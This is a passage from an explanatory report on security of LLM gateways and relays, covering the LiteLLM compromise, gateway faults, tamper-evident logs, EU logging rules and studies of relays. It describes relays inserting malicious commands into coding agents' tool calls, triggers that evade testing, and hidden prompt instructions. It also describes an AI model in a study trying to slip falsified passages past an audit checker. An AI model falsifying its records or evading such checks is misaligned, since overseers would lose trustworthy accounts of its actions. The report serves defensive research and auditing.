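Keyless signing would not have stopped the October attack. The attacker had changed the workflow on that same main branch, so a build from the lookalike source could have received a certificate with the expected identity. In its guide, LiteLLM advises users to check the exact workflow and branch, which helps against a signature from another workflow but not against one from the workflow the attacker had changed.

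It would have helped afterwards, because there would have been no stored key to steal and investigators could have connected the signature with the workflow that produced it. LiteLLM could also have watched the public log for unexpected signatures. An alert at 11:46 might have got the release removed sooner than Upwind's report did, if it reached someone who was awake and the attacker could not switch it off through GitHub.

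Two of the other changes should make the gateway harder to break into, but neither protects against an attacker who can publish a new version of it. On 12 November, LiteLLM made a private registry available so that customers could install the most serious security fixes before attackers could study them. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, examined LiteLLM's code for vulnerabilities under a programme it runs with OpenAI, and LiteLLM announced on 23 November that fixes were on the way.

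The guide also advises against using the "latest" label in production and recommends a fixed version or, better, an exact image hash. Either would have protected existing installations on 21 October, because they would have moved to 1.107.0 only if their operators had chosen it.

On 2 November, LiteLLM announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of versions with longer support. This could reduce the pressure that led it to relax the approval rule in October. Restoring the office device would make a repeat harder, but the rule would still be only as strong as the protection on the owner's account.

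An approval step outside GitHub would be more reliable. With an equivalent of npm's staged publishing on PyPI, requiring a separate login and a second person's approval, the attacker would have had to compromise something that the GitHub owner's token did not control. The approver would also have needed to look at the files, though an unexpected approval request at 4:40 in the morning might have been enough of a warning.

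## Gateway faults in 2026 that changed requests and exposed secrets in logs

LiteLLM also had two faults in 2026 that involved no attacker. For six days in July, the gateway rearranged requests from some customers' coding agents, and in March it could copy credentials into its own logs.

### Six days of moved system messages

A coding agent resends the whole conversation with every request. With prompt caching, model providers store the text they have already processed and charge less when a new request begins with the same text. For Claude, reading text from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price. Writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal price if it is stored for five minutes, and twice the normal price if it is stored for an hour. The discount stops at the first difference from an earlier request, so a change near the top of the conversation removes the discount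 from most of it.

On 28 May, Claude Code began placing system messages in the middle of conversations, which only newer Claude models accept. LiteLLM reports that some sessions on Amazon Bedrock then failed. The affected companies had given an older model a custom name, so Claude Code could not identify its version and used the newest features. One enterprise customer fixed the errors with a patch that moved every system message to the top of the request, and asked LiteLLM to adopt it. LiteLLM released the patch in version 1.91.0 on 4 July.

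Claude Code added a new system message about every three turns. Each time the gateway moved one to the top, the start of the request changed, and the provider had to process the conversation again. For the customers who reported the problem, the cache hit rate in running sessions fell from roughly 90% to 25–45%, and a team's daily spending rose two- to threefold.

These figures fit together reasonably well. If every token that misses the cache goes back into the five-minute cache, the average input price before the fault was 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.25, or about 0.22 of the normal price. With hit rates of 25–45%, it rose to between 0.73 and 0.96, 3.4 to 4.5 times as much. Total spending rose less, presumably because the model's replies cost the same whether or not the cache works.

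Every request succeeded and the answers were correct. A customer noticed the spending and cache figures on 6 July and reported them on 8 July. LiteLLM released a fix two days later. It had tested the patch only with single-message requests, which could not show the effect on a long conversation. The human reviewer saw a small change with passing tests, the AI review tools flagged no problems, and no automated test measured cache use. LiteLLM now runs long Claude Code sessions against the real service every week and checks their cache use and spending.

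A gateway that can move an instruction can also reword or omit it. None of the checks that the July version passed tested whether the provider received the agent's request unchanged, so someone who deliberately altered prompts might have gone unnoticed for at least as long.

This fault is an imperfect guide to a deliberate attack. It showed up in the bill only because the gateway kept changing the beginning of each conversation, and an attacker could avoid disrupting the cache that way. The fault also affected everyone who used that route, so one attentive customer could discover it for everyone, whereas an attacker could target a single team. However, the fault moved messages without changing their wording, while an attacker would presumably want different answers or actions, which somebody might notice.

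LiteLLM still moves system messages to the top on Bedrock's other interface, Converse, because it accepts them nowhere else. This makes it hard to write a rule that simply forbids gateways to change requests, since Converse needs a change that is a fault on the other route.

### A filter that copied secrets into the logs

The earlier fault, which LiteLLM dates to 18 March, was in how it logged filter results. While LiteLLM handles a request, it keeps the request's headers in memory, including the one that carries the caller's credential. Some filters that organisations wrote themselves returned the complete request data, including these headers, instead of just a result. LiteLLM then logged everything these filters returned, with the credential in plain text.

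The credentials could appear in the spending logs, where administrators could see them, and in traces, which are step-by-step records of each request. Many organisations send traces to an outside monitoring system, where anyone with access could have read the credentials. LiteLLM rated the fault as high severity and listed its duration as unknown. It told users with such filters to upgrade to version 1.82.3 or later, check any logs they had kept, and replace exposed credentials. For about two and a half hours on 24 March, the two malicious versions were the newest that met this advice.

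The leak also makes the log less reliable as evidence of who sent a request, because someone who found a developer's key in a trace could use it to send requests that the gateway would record under the developer's name.

Hostile code that did the same thing on purpose would be hard to tell from a carelessly written filter. It would send the secrets only to systems that the organisation already used for monitoring, so an alert for unfamiliar destinations would not go off. The malware in the March LiteLLM packages, by contrast, sent its data to a lookalike web address. However, an attacker who used the monitoring system this way would need access to it to collect the secrets. After the March fault, the organisation could also search its logs for exposed credentials and replace those it found, whereas malware that sends keys straight to its owner leaves no such record.

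### Three linked log entries

Both faults concern what a gateway's records are worth, and the usual proposal for making records more trustworthy is a tamper-evident log. Each entry in such a log includes a hash of the entry before it. If *e*<sub>i</sub> is the text of entry *i*, its hash is *h*<sub>i</sub> = H(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *e*<sub>i</sub>), where ‖ means that the two pieces are joined before hashing. This small gateway log uses invented hashes, shortened to four characters:

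| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Request received from Ana's key | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 09:01 Filter blocked a reply containing customer data | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | 09:02 Error message sent to Ana | 7be2 | 19d5 |

A week later, somebody changes "blocked" to "passed" in entry 2. The hash of entry 2 is now c830, but entry 3 still contains 7be2, so anyone who recalculates the chain finds the break. The editor can repair it by putting c830 into entry 3 and recalculating that entry's hash, which becomes 5f06. All the links then match again, and only a person who had written down 19d5 beforehand could tell that the log had changed.

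The protection therefore depends on someone outside keeping a recent hash, a practice called anchoring. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposed safety check for robots controlled by language models, anchors its log periodically, and the interval determines how much recent history an attacker could destroy without immediate detection. It suggests anchoring after every privileged action where the risk is high. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for approving agents' actions, lets operators copy the latest hash to storage that prevents changes or to a public transparency log. The copy must be outside the operator's control because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log that the operator controls still requires trust in the operator.

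In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured what each layer of protection adds by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 agent actions at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because there is no later entry to check it against. The 90% detection rate depends on the positions they chose, since only one entry in 10,000 has this weakness. Adding a combined hash for every batch of 100 entries exposed the remaining edit and deletion.

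The chain could not expose a fork, in which the operator shows two people different continuations of the same log, because each version is internally consistent. Only publishing the batch hashes on a public blockchain revealed all ten forks. The complete system added about 48 millionths of a second to a typical action. Publishing would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheap blockchain, so cost is not much of an obstacle, at least for the hashes.

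After the March fault, an organisation would want to delete the exposed credentials from its records, but deleting an entry from a hash-chained log breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive content and keeping it outside the hashed part of each row, which holds only a hash of the content. The operator can later erase the content without breaking the chain.

### False entries and missing ones

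If the filter in the example had let the customer data through and the gateway had still written "blocked" at 09:01, the chain would have passed verification from the first day. A tamper-evident gateway log would likewise have passed verification throughout the six days in July, whatever it recorded about the requests.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, gave aider, a real coding agent, a hash-linked log and made it write a false record while it ran. In 14 runs aider left a model reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for their own system, whose log, once an attacker fully controls the machine, can protect older entries but can't guarantee that new ones are true.

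Careful reading doesn't make up for this. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 agent records, then asked three AI models and a panel of people which records had been altered. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. The people, deciding by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%.

Uncompromised software can also leave gaps in its records. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, it rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and one similar problem, the saved records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model, although each record looked complete.

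Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a single record is not enough to detect an omission. Suppose an agent's log shows two emails, both approved by a person. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, but the claim "a person approved every email" is true only in the first. Any rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict in both cases, so it cannot safely answer "true". Signatures and hash links don't help, because they are also identical in both cases.

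A record kept by a separate system can distinguish the two. In Zhao's teaching example, a firm's signed agent log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, while the mail server shows four from the same account. The mismatch proves that the log is not a full account of what left the firm, but it doesn't prove who sent the fourth email, since a person may have used the account.

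In Zhao's argument, one well-documented violation is enough to refute a claim that every action had approval, but to support the claim an auditor needs independent records that would have shown any violation. An organisation whose traffic all goes through one gateway may have no such records for its prompts and responses. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) notes that a gateway's operator controls both the routing decisions and the logs of them.

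### How well a second record works

Dai and colleagues also built a second record and measured how much it caught. A proxy between the agent and the model logged every request and reply, and a separate monitor logged the programs the agent started and the files it changed. The agent could not write to either log. A program then compared the logs with the agent's own record, looking for anything that appeared in one but not the other.

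The strictest test used only comparison rules fixed before the runs. The program found 64 of 66 alterations. It falsely flagged invented material in none of the 84 unaltered records, though it did find real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them.

An earlier test had detected 109 of 115 alterations but produced more false alarms. With only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, 37 of 115 clean records raised an alarm, mostly because of one harmless quirk in how runs end. After they added exceptions for what they had seen, only one clean record did. A gateway would probably need a longer list of exceptions, since it translates between formats and may deliberately mask personal data.

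They also asked an AI model that knew the rules to slip false passages past the program. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. After a one-line correction, the program caught all 50 attempts in a second round but also raised two false alarms among 21 clean records from one agent.

These results are encouraging for checking an agent that may not be trustworthy, but the proxy in the experiment sat in the same position as a gateway. A gateway's record is a good check on the agent, but if someone has compromised the gateway, that record is itself suspect and must be checked against one from another source.

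### The records available when the gateway is suspect

Four kinds of record could serve, and each would reveal different things:

| Record | Altered prompt | Altered response | Gateway log edited later | Gateway log false or incomplete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's usage records | Sometimes, through token counts or cache use | Rarely, because they count the original response | Only if the edit changed a count or a cost | Reveals missing or invented requests |
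| Provider's stored requests and responses | Yes, when compared with the agent's transcript | Yes, when compared with the transcript | Yes, if the log contained the text | Yes, for requests that reached this provider |
| Agent's local transcript | Yes, when compared with the provider's copy | Yes, when compared with the provider's copy | Yes, if the log contained the text | Yes, for this agent's requests |
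| Copy of the gateway's log in locked storage | No | No | Yes | No |

Usage records are the easiest to get, because providers need them for billing. A compromised gateway cannot rewrite them. They would have shown the July fault, but not a change of a few words that left the length and caching about the same.

The provider's stored text, if it exists, is much more informative. Anthropic keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days by default, and some enterprise customers can arrange for it to keep none. An organisation that chooses zero retention for privacy gives up its best evidence against its own gateway. Customers also need a way to retrieve the text. Dai and colleagues retrieved it for all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and the provider's copies matched their proxy's log byte for byte. They tested only one provider, but the result shows that an outsider can check a middle layer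 this way. If providers signed their responses, an agent could do part of this check immediately.

The comparison also needs the agent's transcript. In July, the two records would have shown system messages in different places, if the transcript recorded them.

Transcripts are weaker evidence than the provider's records because the developer, or malware on the developer's machine, can change them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves them as plain text files and deletes them after 30 days unless the user changes the period. It keeps them so that developers can resume sessions, not as evidence.

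An organisation could make a more reliable record on the same machine, for instance by having the client add each response to a transparency log. *AgentSight* (2025) instead monitors the agent from inside the operating system using eBPF, which runs small, checked programs in the system's core. It captures the agent's messages despite their encryption, along with its actions on the machine. A bug like SWE-agent's could not make the agent leave something out of this record, but an attacker who had taken over the whole machine might be able to switch the monitoring off.

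A record of actions matters because a false statement can appear in every copy of a conversation. Dai and colleagues built a case in which software changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the agent's record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. The separate monitor had recorded how the test program ended, and it exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. If a gateway changed both a tool call and the explanation beside it, the command that ran on the developer's machine would be similarly hard to disguise.

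Locked storage, which accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions, would have preserved every log entry from before the October release of LiteLLM. It would also have preserved the credentials that leaked in March, so an organisation that uses it should remove or encrypt secrets before storing logs in it.

### What EU law requires of logs

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. It treats a system as high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment or biometric identification (Annex III), or because it is part of a regulated product (Annex I). Whether the requirement applies to a gateway therefore depends on the application it serves, and many coding agents will not be subject to the requirement.

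Article 12 requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after it goes on sale and while it is in use. The article sets minimum log contents, including the time of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification systems.

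Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. This may be a different company from the one that runs the model. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to keep logs for at least six months too and to monitor the system's operation (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both retention duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. A deployer that uses an outside relay probably doesn't control the relay's logs, so it would not have to keep them under either article.

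None of the three articles requires tamper evidence, and Bindschaedler and colleagues read Article 12 the same way. A duty to keep logs presumably means keeping them unaltered, but an organisation doesn't have to be able to prove that it did. The articles also don't require a second record. Zhao objects that Article 12 requires recording without specifying which records would settle a given claim or who should write them.

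Technical standards may eventually require more. Zhao lists an international standard on AI logging at the final-draft stage and a European one awaiting approval. A September 2026 draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, requires agents' audit records to be tamper-evident but is not legally binding. Its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum without showing that someone had changed a message's recipient.

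The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed all three articles to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

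Once the duties apply, an organisation could meet the retention requirement by keeping a gateway log for six months. By default, Anthropic's stored text and Claude Code's transcripts would be deleted after 30 days. An investigator looking into a suspected alteration in the third month would have the log, but probably not the two records to check it against.

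## Measurements of commercial relays in 2026

A relay's customers can't inspect its software or logs, so they can only test it by sending requests and examining the responses. Two studies did this in 2026. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) tested 428 relays and found nine that inserted malicious code into tool calls. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 20 and confirmed no insertions. However, some of those 20 relays returned tool calls that the researchers had disabled, and some reported thousands more input tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) than the official service did for the same request.

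### 428 relays from marketplaces and public lists

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 relays on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify. They also collected 400 free relays from public communities. Most of the 428 came from Chinese-language sites, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed blog post about the paper. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) reports that thousands of anonymous sellers resell access to OpenAI and Anthropic because developers in China have only restricted access.

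The researchers opened an account with each relay and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The agent worked on realistic tasks that involved running commands, installing packages and changing files. The sandbox executed every tool call the relay returned and monitored for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A second AI agent then reviewed the suspicious runs and classified them as harmless changes, possible attacks or confirmed attacks. The researchers also planted credentials in the traffic, including Amazon Web Services (AWS) logins and the key to an Ethereum wallet, to see whether anyone would use them.

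They counted an insertion only if the relay had replaced a command or a package with one that an attacker controlled.

| What happened | 28 paid relays | 400 free relays |
|---|---|---|
| Relay inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Relay did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a planted AWS credential afterwards | 0 | 17 |
| Someone took cryptocurrency with a planted key | 0 | 1 |

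One of the two conditional relays behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other inserted code only when the agent seemed to be working on a Rust or Go project without step-by-step approval. A developer who tried the first relay briefly, or who read every command before approving it on the second, would have seen nothing wrong.

The credential results are harder to interpret. They show that someone used a credential after it had passed through a relay, but *The Cost of Proxies* points out that the thief may have been another service further along the route, or someone running an automated credential scanner. The same doubt applies to the cryptocurrency, which was worth less than $50. A stolen key harms its owner whoever took it, but the figures don't show that 17 relay operators stole credentials.

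The measurements also don't show whether paying for a relay makes it safer. Nobody used a credential that had passed through any of the 28 paid relays. But if paid relays leaked credentials at the same rate as free ones (17 in 400), there would still be about a 30% chance of seeing no leaks among 28. Liu and colleagues conclude that paying makes the service more reliable but doesn't prove that tool calls arrive unchanged.

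### How honest relays can expose their users

A relay may buy its own access from another relay. In one example from the paper, a developer pays a reseller on Taobao, who gets keys from a larger aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the company running the model. All four can read and change the request, but the developer chose only the reseller. An honest reseller can therefore deliver a malicious tool call without knowing it.

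Liu and colleagues ran two decoy studies to see how this happens. In the first, they leaked one of their OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups popular with relay operators. People used it to generate 100 million GPT-5.4 tokens, and the traffic included more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers couldn't always tell whether relay operators, unrelated people or someone further along a chain had used the key.

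In the second study, researchers set up decoy relays with known weaknesses or weak passwords on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, many of which were probably routine scanning. Other people then sent about 2 billion tokens of real users' traffic through the decoys. This traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and 99 credentials in readable text.

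In 401 of the 440 sessions, the agent approved its own tool calls, so an attacker in the researchers' position could have changed a command and had it run without anyone checking it. The study observed this exposure but not an actual attack, and the researchers kept only summary data and hashes. Nine in 428 still seems an incomplete measure of the risk, because a relay that passed every test could later start using an insecure supplier.

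### Twenty relays offering GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays from a more respectable part of the market. They found candidates by asking four AI chatbots for recommendations and by searching community lists and the web. Each relay had to offer GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, publish its prices, have an English interface, and accept a credit card or PayPal with a minimum deposit of no more than $15. Ten charged less than the official price, nine about the same and one more. The researchers tested the relays from the United States in early October 2026 and again 11 to 18 days later, and sent the same requests to the official services for comparison.

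The researchers looked for inserted code by asking the relays for ordinary programming help and setup instructions. An automated screen checked the responses for lookalike package names, unfamiliar web addresses, dangerous commands and encoded text. It flagged 91 of 3,332 relay responses over the two rounds, and the researchers judged all 91 harmless after reading them in context. Several only recommended a well-known library that the task didn't strictly need.

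The researchers also checked whether the relays respected a setting that tells the model not to call any tools. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls when asked for Claude Opus 5. All 30 calls, 24 of them from one relay, named a dummy tool that the researchers had included in the request and told the model not to use. A fifth relay returned two calls to a web search tool that the request had not offered. The official services returned no tool calls. In the second round, the relays returned none either.

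The researchers never ran these calls, and a dummy tool could hardly have done damage. They couldn't tell whether the relay had added the calls, dropped the setting before forwarding the request, or mistranslated between formats. In each case, an application that relies on the setting as a safeguard would still receive forbidden calls. The setting has to pass through the relay, which can drop it, so Wu and colleagues advise applications to reject forbidden tool calls themselves.

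In the second round, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. For one question to GPT-6 Astra, the official service counted 36 input tokens, while three of the relays reported 4,416 to 4,418, of which 4,224 came from the cache. A relay that put the same hidden instructions in front of every request would produce a large, constant and cached surplus like this. But the relay writes the usage report, so it could also have invented the number.

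A relay's bill can match its reported usage and still include charges for extra tokens. Six relays let customers look up their balance, and at all six the deductions matched the reported usage at the listed prices to the cent. One of the six was also among the five with large surpluses, so its customers were paying for the extra tokens. Cached input made up about 11 of the 40 cents it charged for the second round's GPT-6 Astra requests. The July fault in LiteLLM became visible because customers could see the provider's own usage figures, but a relay's customers usually see only the relay's figures.

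If the hidden instructions exist, they are more worrying for oversight than the cost, because someone other than the developer would be telling the model how to behave, and the developer's logs would show only the developer's own instructions.

### Why the two studies' rates don't combine

Neither sample was random, so the combined rate of malicious code insertion, nine of 448 relays or 2%, does not describe any real group of relays. The April sample came largely from anonymous sellers and free public lists, and *The Cost of Proxies* calls it a convenience sample from the part of the market most likely to cause trouble. Wu and colleagues excluded relays that lacked an English interface or took only cryptocurrency, which probably ruled out many of the sellers in the April study.

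The tasks differed even more. Liu and colleagues ran a working agent with real tools, and its traffic contained credentials worth stealing. Wu and colleagues sent standalone questions with tools switched off, so a relay that attacks only by rewriting genuine tool calls would have had nothing to rewrite. They screened the text of the answers instead and did not test for stolen credentials.

The studies also counted different things. Nine in 428 is a share of relays, while zero in 3,332 is a share of responses. Responses from one operator are not independent trials, since an honest operator will presumably be honest in all of them. Zero in 3,332 therefore doesn't put the rate of confirmed insertions below 0.09% with 95% confidence, as it would if every response were independent. The number of relays is the more useful figure, and 20 is small. Even if 2.1% of the relays that met Wu and colleagues'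 entry rules inserted code, as in the April sample, 20 relays picked at random would include none of them about 65% of the time, so the two results are consistent.

Larger samples would give better estimates for the market, but they wouldn't prove that a particular relay is safe. Suppose a relay alters a share *s* of sessions at random. The chance that *n* test sessions all look clean is (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the relay alters one session in 1,000, a tester who runs 100 sessions will miss it about 90% of the time, and would need roughly 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

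This calculation is too optimistic for a relay that waits for a condition. If the relay acts only on unattended Rust sessions, a million attended Python sessions will all be clean. Wu and colleagues planned 185 requests per round for every relay and model. That might have been enough to get past a 50-request delay, but their standalone questions didn't resemble an unattended coding project. Liu and colleagues found two triggers and acknowledge that other relays in their sample may have had triggers they never set off. They conclude that "no fixed-length client test can guarantee that the router is benign".

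### Is the advertised model answering?

A relay can also make money by charging for an expensive model and running a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes an endpoint that charged the official GPT-5 price while its answers matched the profile of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another endpoint advertised an older version of Gemini, charged about seven times that model's price, and returned answers that matched a newer version.

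Substituting a different model weakens oversight even when every answer is harmless. An organisation may have approved the original model after testing how it handles dangerous requests, and those results don't apply to the substitute.

Tests for substitution look for behavior that distinguishes one model from another. *KBF* (2026) uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, including some that the model reliably gets wrong. Wu and colleagues adapted this idea by choosing, for each of the two models, 25 questions that the model usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official service, then compared the shares of correct answers.

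They estimated how well the test works by mixing saved answers from the official service with answers from a cheaper model. The table shows how often the test detected the mixture.

| Advertised model | Cheaper model mixed in | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 54% | 99.5% | 100% |
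| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 78% | 100% |

A relay that replaced a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra answers with GPT-6 Luna would nearly always have passed. Luna's training data is more recent than Astra's, so questions about recent events don't distinguish the two models. Real detection rates may well be lower than those in the table, because the researchers chose the questions using the same saved answers from the cheaper models. Simulated relays that replaced no answers never failed the test, but the simulations reused a small set of official answers, so they provide little evidence of how often an honest relay would fail.

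In the first round, the test flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten for at least one model. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the link between low prices and different answers is plausible but not established. The flagged differences varied greatly in size. One cheap relay answered 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official service, while another was flagged for scoring 94% on GPT-6 Astra, compared with 99%.

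The second round flagged six of these nine relays again and two others for the first time. One of those two charged the full price and had matched the official service on GPT-6 Astra in early October, but by 20 October it was 25 percentage points behind. Some of its answers said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while others to the same question were correct, so it may have been sending part of its traffic to an older model. A customer who tested it only at the start of the month would not have found the problem.

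A flag doesn't prove substitution, because changed instructions can also lower a model's score. In an early trial, Claude Opus 5 answered 6 of 40 questions correctly when the researchers told it to decline if it didn't know, and 20 of 40 after they removed that instruction. All five relays with large token surpluses were among the six that the test flagged twice, which would fit hidden instructions at least as well as a cheaper model. Another relay was flagged in the second round only because it refused 29 of 135 harmless Claude Opus 5 requests, while the official service refused one.

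*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test that uses requests for random digits or coin tosses instead of factual questions. Language models are poor at randomness, and each has its own biases, such as overusing certain numbers or repeating too rarely. A program learns these biases from the genuine model and from likely substitutes, then marks any answer that would be unusual for the genuine model.

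The share of unusual answers can also be used to estimate how many requests the relay sends to a substitute model. If the genuine model gives unusual answers at rate *a*, the substitute gives them at rate *q*, and the relay sends a share *ε* of requests to the substitute, the expected rate is *f* = (1 − *ε*)*a* + *εq*. Rearranging gives *ε* = (*f* − *a*) / (*q* − *a*). As an example with invented rates, if *a* is 2%, *q* is 62%, and 16 of 80 answers from the relay are unusual, then *f* is 20% and the estimate of *ε* is 0.18 / 0.60, or about 30%.

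Zhang and colleagues tried this with real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter, which gave 272 combinations of advertised model and substitute. With 30% of requests replaced and 80 queries, the test caught 85% of cases and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest ones. The 85% covers only the 218 combinations that had looked distinguishable beforehand, and the other 54 included models from the same family. If all 54 counted as misses, the detection rate would be about 68%. Models from the same family are also natural choices for a dishonest relay, since customers are less likely to notice the difference.

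Detection takes more queries when the relay swaps the model on a smaller share of requests. In an easier version of the test, about eight queries were enough when the share was 40%, but 64 were needed at 5%. Halving the share roughly doubles the number of queries needed when the two models are easy to tell apart, and quadruples it when they are very similar.

IRIS also has a problem with models that several companies host. Zhang and colleagues compared providers of the same open-weight model, and the test distinguished them in 14 of 15 pairs. The providers ran the model with different numerical precision or different low-level software, so a relay that switched between two honest hosts could fail the test. Whether such a failure is a false alarm depends on what the customer thought they were buying, but it isn't evidence of a cheaper model. Wu and colleagues' questions are probably less sensitive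 to these differences, since both copies would usually answer correctly.

A dishonest relay can also be set up to pass the test. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which a weaker model learned to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. A relay might instead recognise a request for random digits and send only that request to the real model. Wu and colleagues did not test their method against either trick. No substitution test would detect a relay that serves the advertised model but rewrites its tool calls.

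### Gates, screens and logs on the user's machine

Testing a relay in advance can't show that it is safe, so the remaining option without the provider's help is to check each tool call as it arrives. Liu and colleagues sent altered tool calls to four agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code, and none checked whether the response matched what the model had produced. In a July 2026 experiment, Fu and colleagues found that without added safeguards, none of the four coding agents they tested resisted altered responses.

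Liu and colleagues evaluated three defences that users can install and run on their own side, so the relay can't switch them off. The figures come from artificial examples the researchers generated, not from the relays they surveyed.

| Defence | Altered commands caught | Swapped package names caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate that blocks by default | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
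| Append-only log | Records only | Records only | None |

The gate allows a command to download files only from listed websites and to install only listed packages. It stopped all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked 1% of 1,000 harmless commands. Every false alarm involved a download from a legitimate mirror site missing from the list, so an organisation could reduce false alarms by adding such sites. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* notes that the list of packages is essential. A gate that checked only websites would miss a swapped package name, because the malicious package comes from the same registry as the real one.

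An attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time by staying within what it allowed. Liu and colleagues still consider it the strongest of the three defences, but only as a coarse filter. The gate would probably have stopped careless attackers, but the survey doesn't show how many of the nine relays were careless.

The gate also has to block commands when it fails. Developers can build one for Claude Code with a hook, a script that runs before each tool call. According to the same blog post, if the script crashes or takes too long, Claude Code continues with its normal approval process, and in a session with automatic approval, the command runs. A mistyped file path in the settings disables the gate without warning. Developers should therefore test the gate with a forbidden command first.

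Anomaly screening scores each tool call on features such as risky command patterns and unusually random text. It needs no list of approved sites, but it makes many more mistakes. At the measured rates, if an agent made 1,000 tool calls and a relay altered one, the developer would get about 67 false alarms and at most one real one. Raising the alarm threshold so that only 1% of harmless calls are flagged cuts the false alarms to about ten, but the screen then catches just 43.5% of altered commands and almost no swapped package names. It also caught only about half of the attacks from relays that attacked only under certain conditions. Liu and colleagues recommend using it to decide which calls a person should review first.

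The log stores each request and response, the relay's address and a hash of the original response. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes. The log can't block anything, and it isn't enough by itself to prove that a relay altered a tool call. To prove that, the customer would need the provider's copy, and the provider account usually belongs to the relay. The customer could check a response independently only if the provider had signed it.

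None of the three defences protects secrets in the request. Xie and colleagues observe that a tool that sees only the responses can't stop a relay from copying what the user sends, so they would keep the readable text inside an enclave. A relay can copy credentials without changing anything, so its customers may not notice until someone uses a stolen key. The log is most useful then, because it shows which sessions went through the relay and therefore which credentials to replace.

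## A proposal for model providers to sign their responses

A package signature covers a gateway's code, not the responses that pass through it. Even if the gateway's software is genuine, an agent that receives a tool call through it can't check whether the model produced the call. Liu and colleagues tested 428 relays and found that nine inserted malicious code into tool calls.

The provider could close this gap by signing each tool call with a private key that the gateway doesn't have. The gateway could still read and forward the call, but any change to it would invalidate the signature. Luo and colleagues designed and tested such a scheme, called sign-c.

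### How email handles the same problem

An email may pass through several organisations' servers, each of which can read and change it. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) lets the recipient detect changes. The sender's mail system signs the message with a private key and publishes the matching public key in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names. The recipient's system looks up the key under the sender's domain and checks the signature. The servers in between don't have to cooperate or be honest.

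With DKIM alone, an attacker can remove a message's signature and the result looks like ordinary mail, because many legitimate messages are unsigned. A later standard, DMARC, lets a domain publish a policy for how recipients should handle messages that fail the checks.

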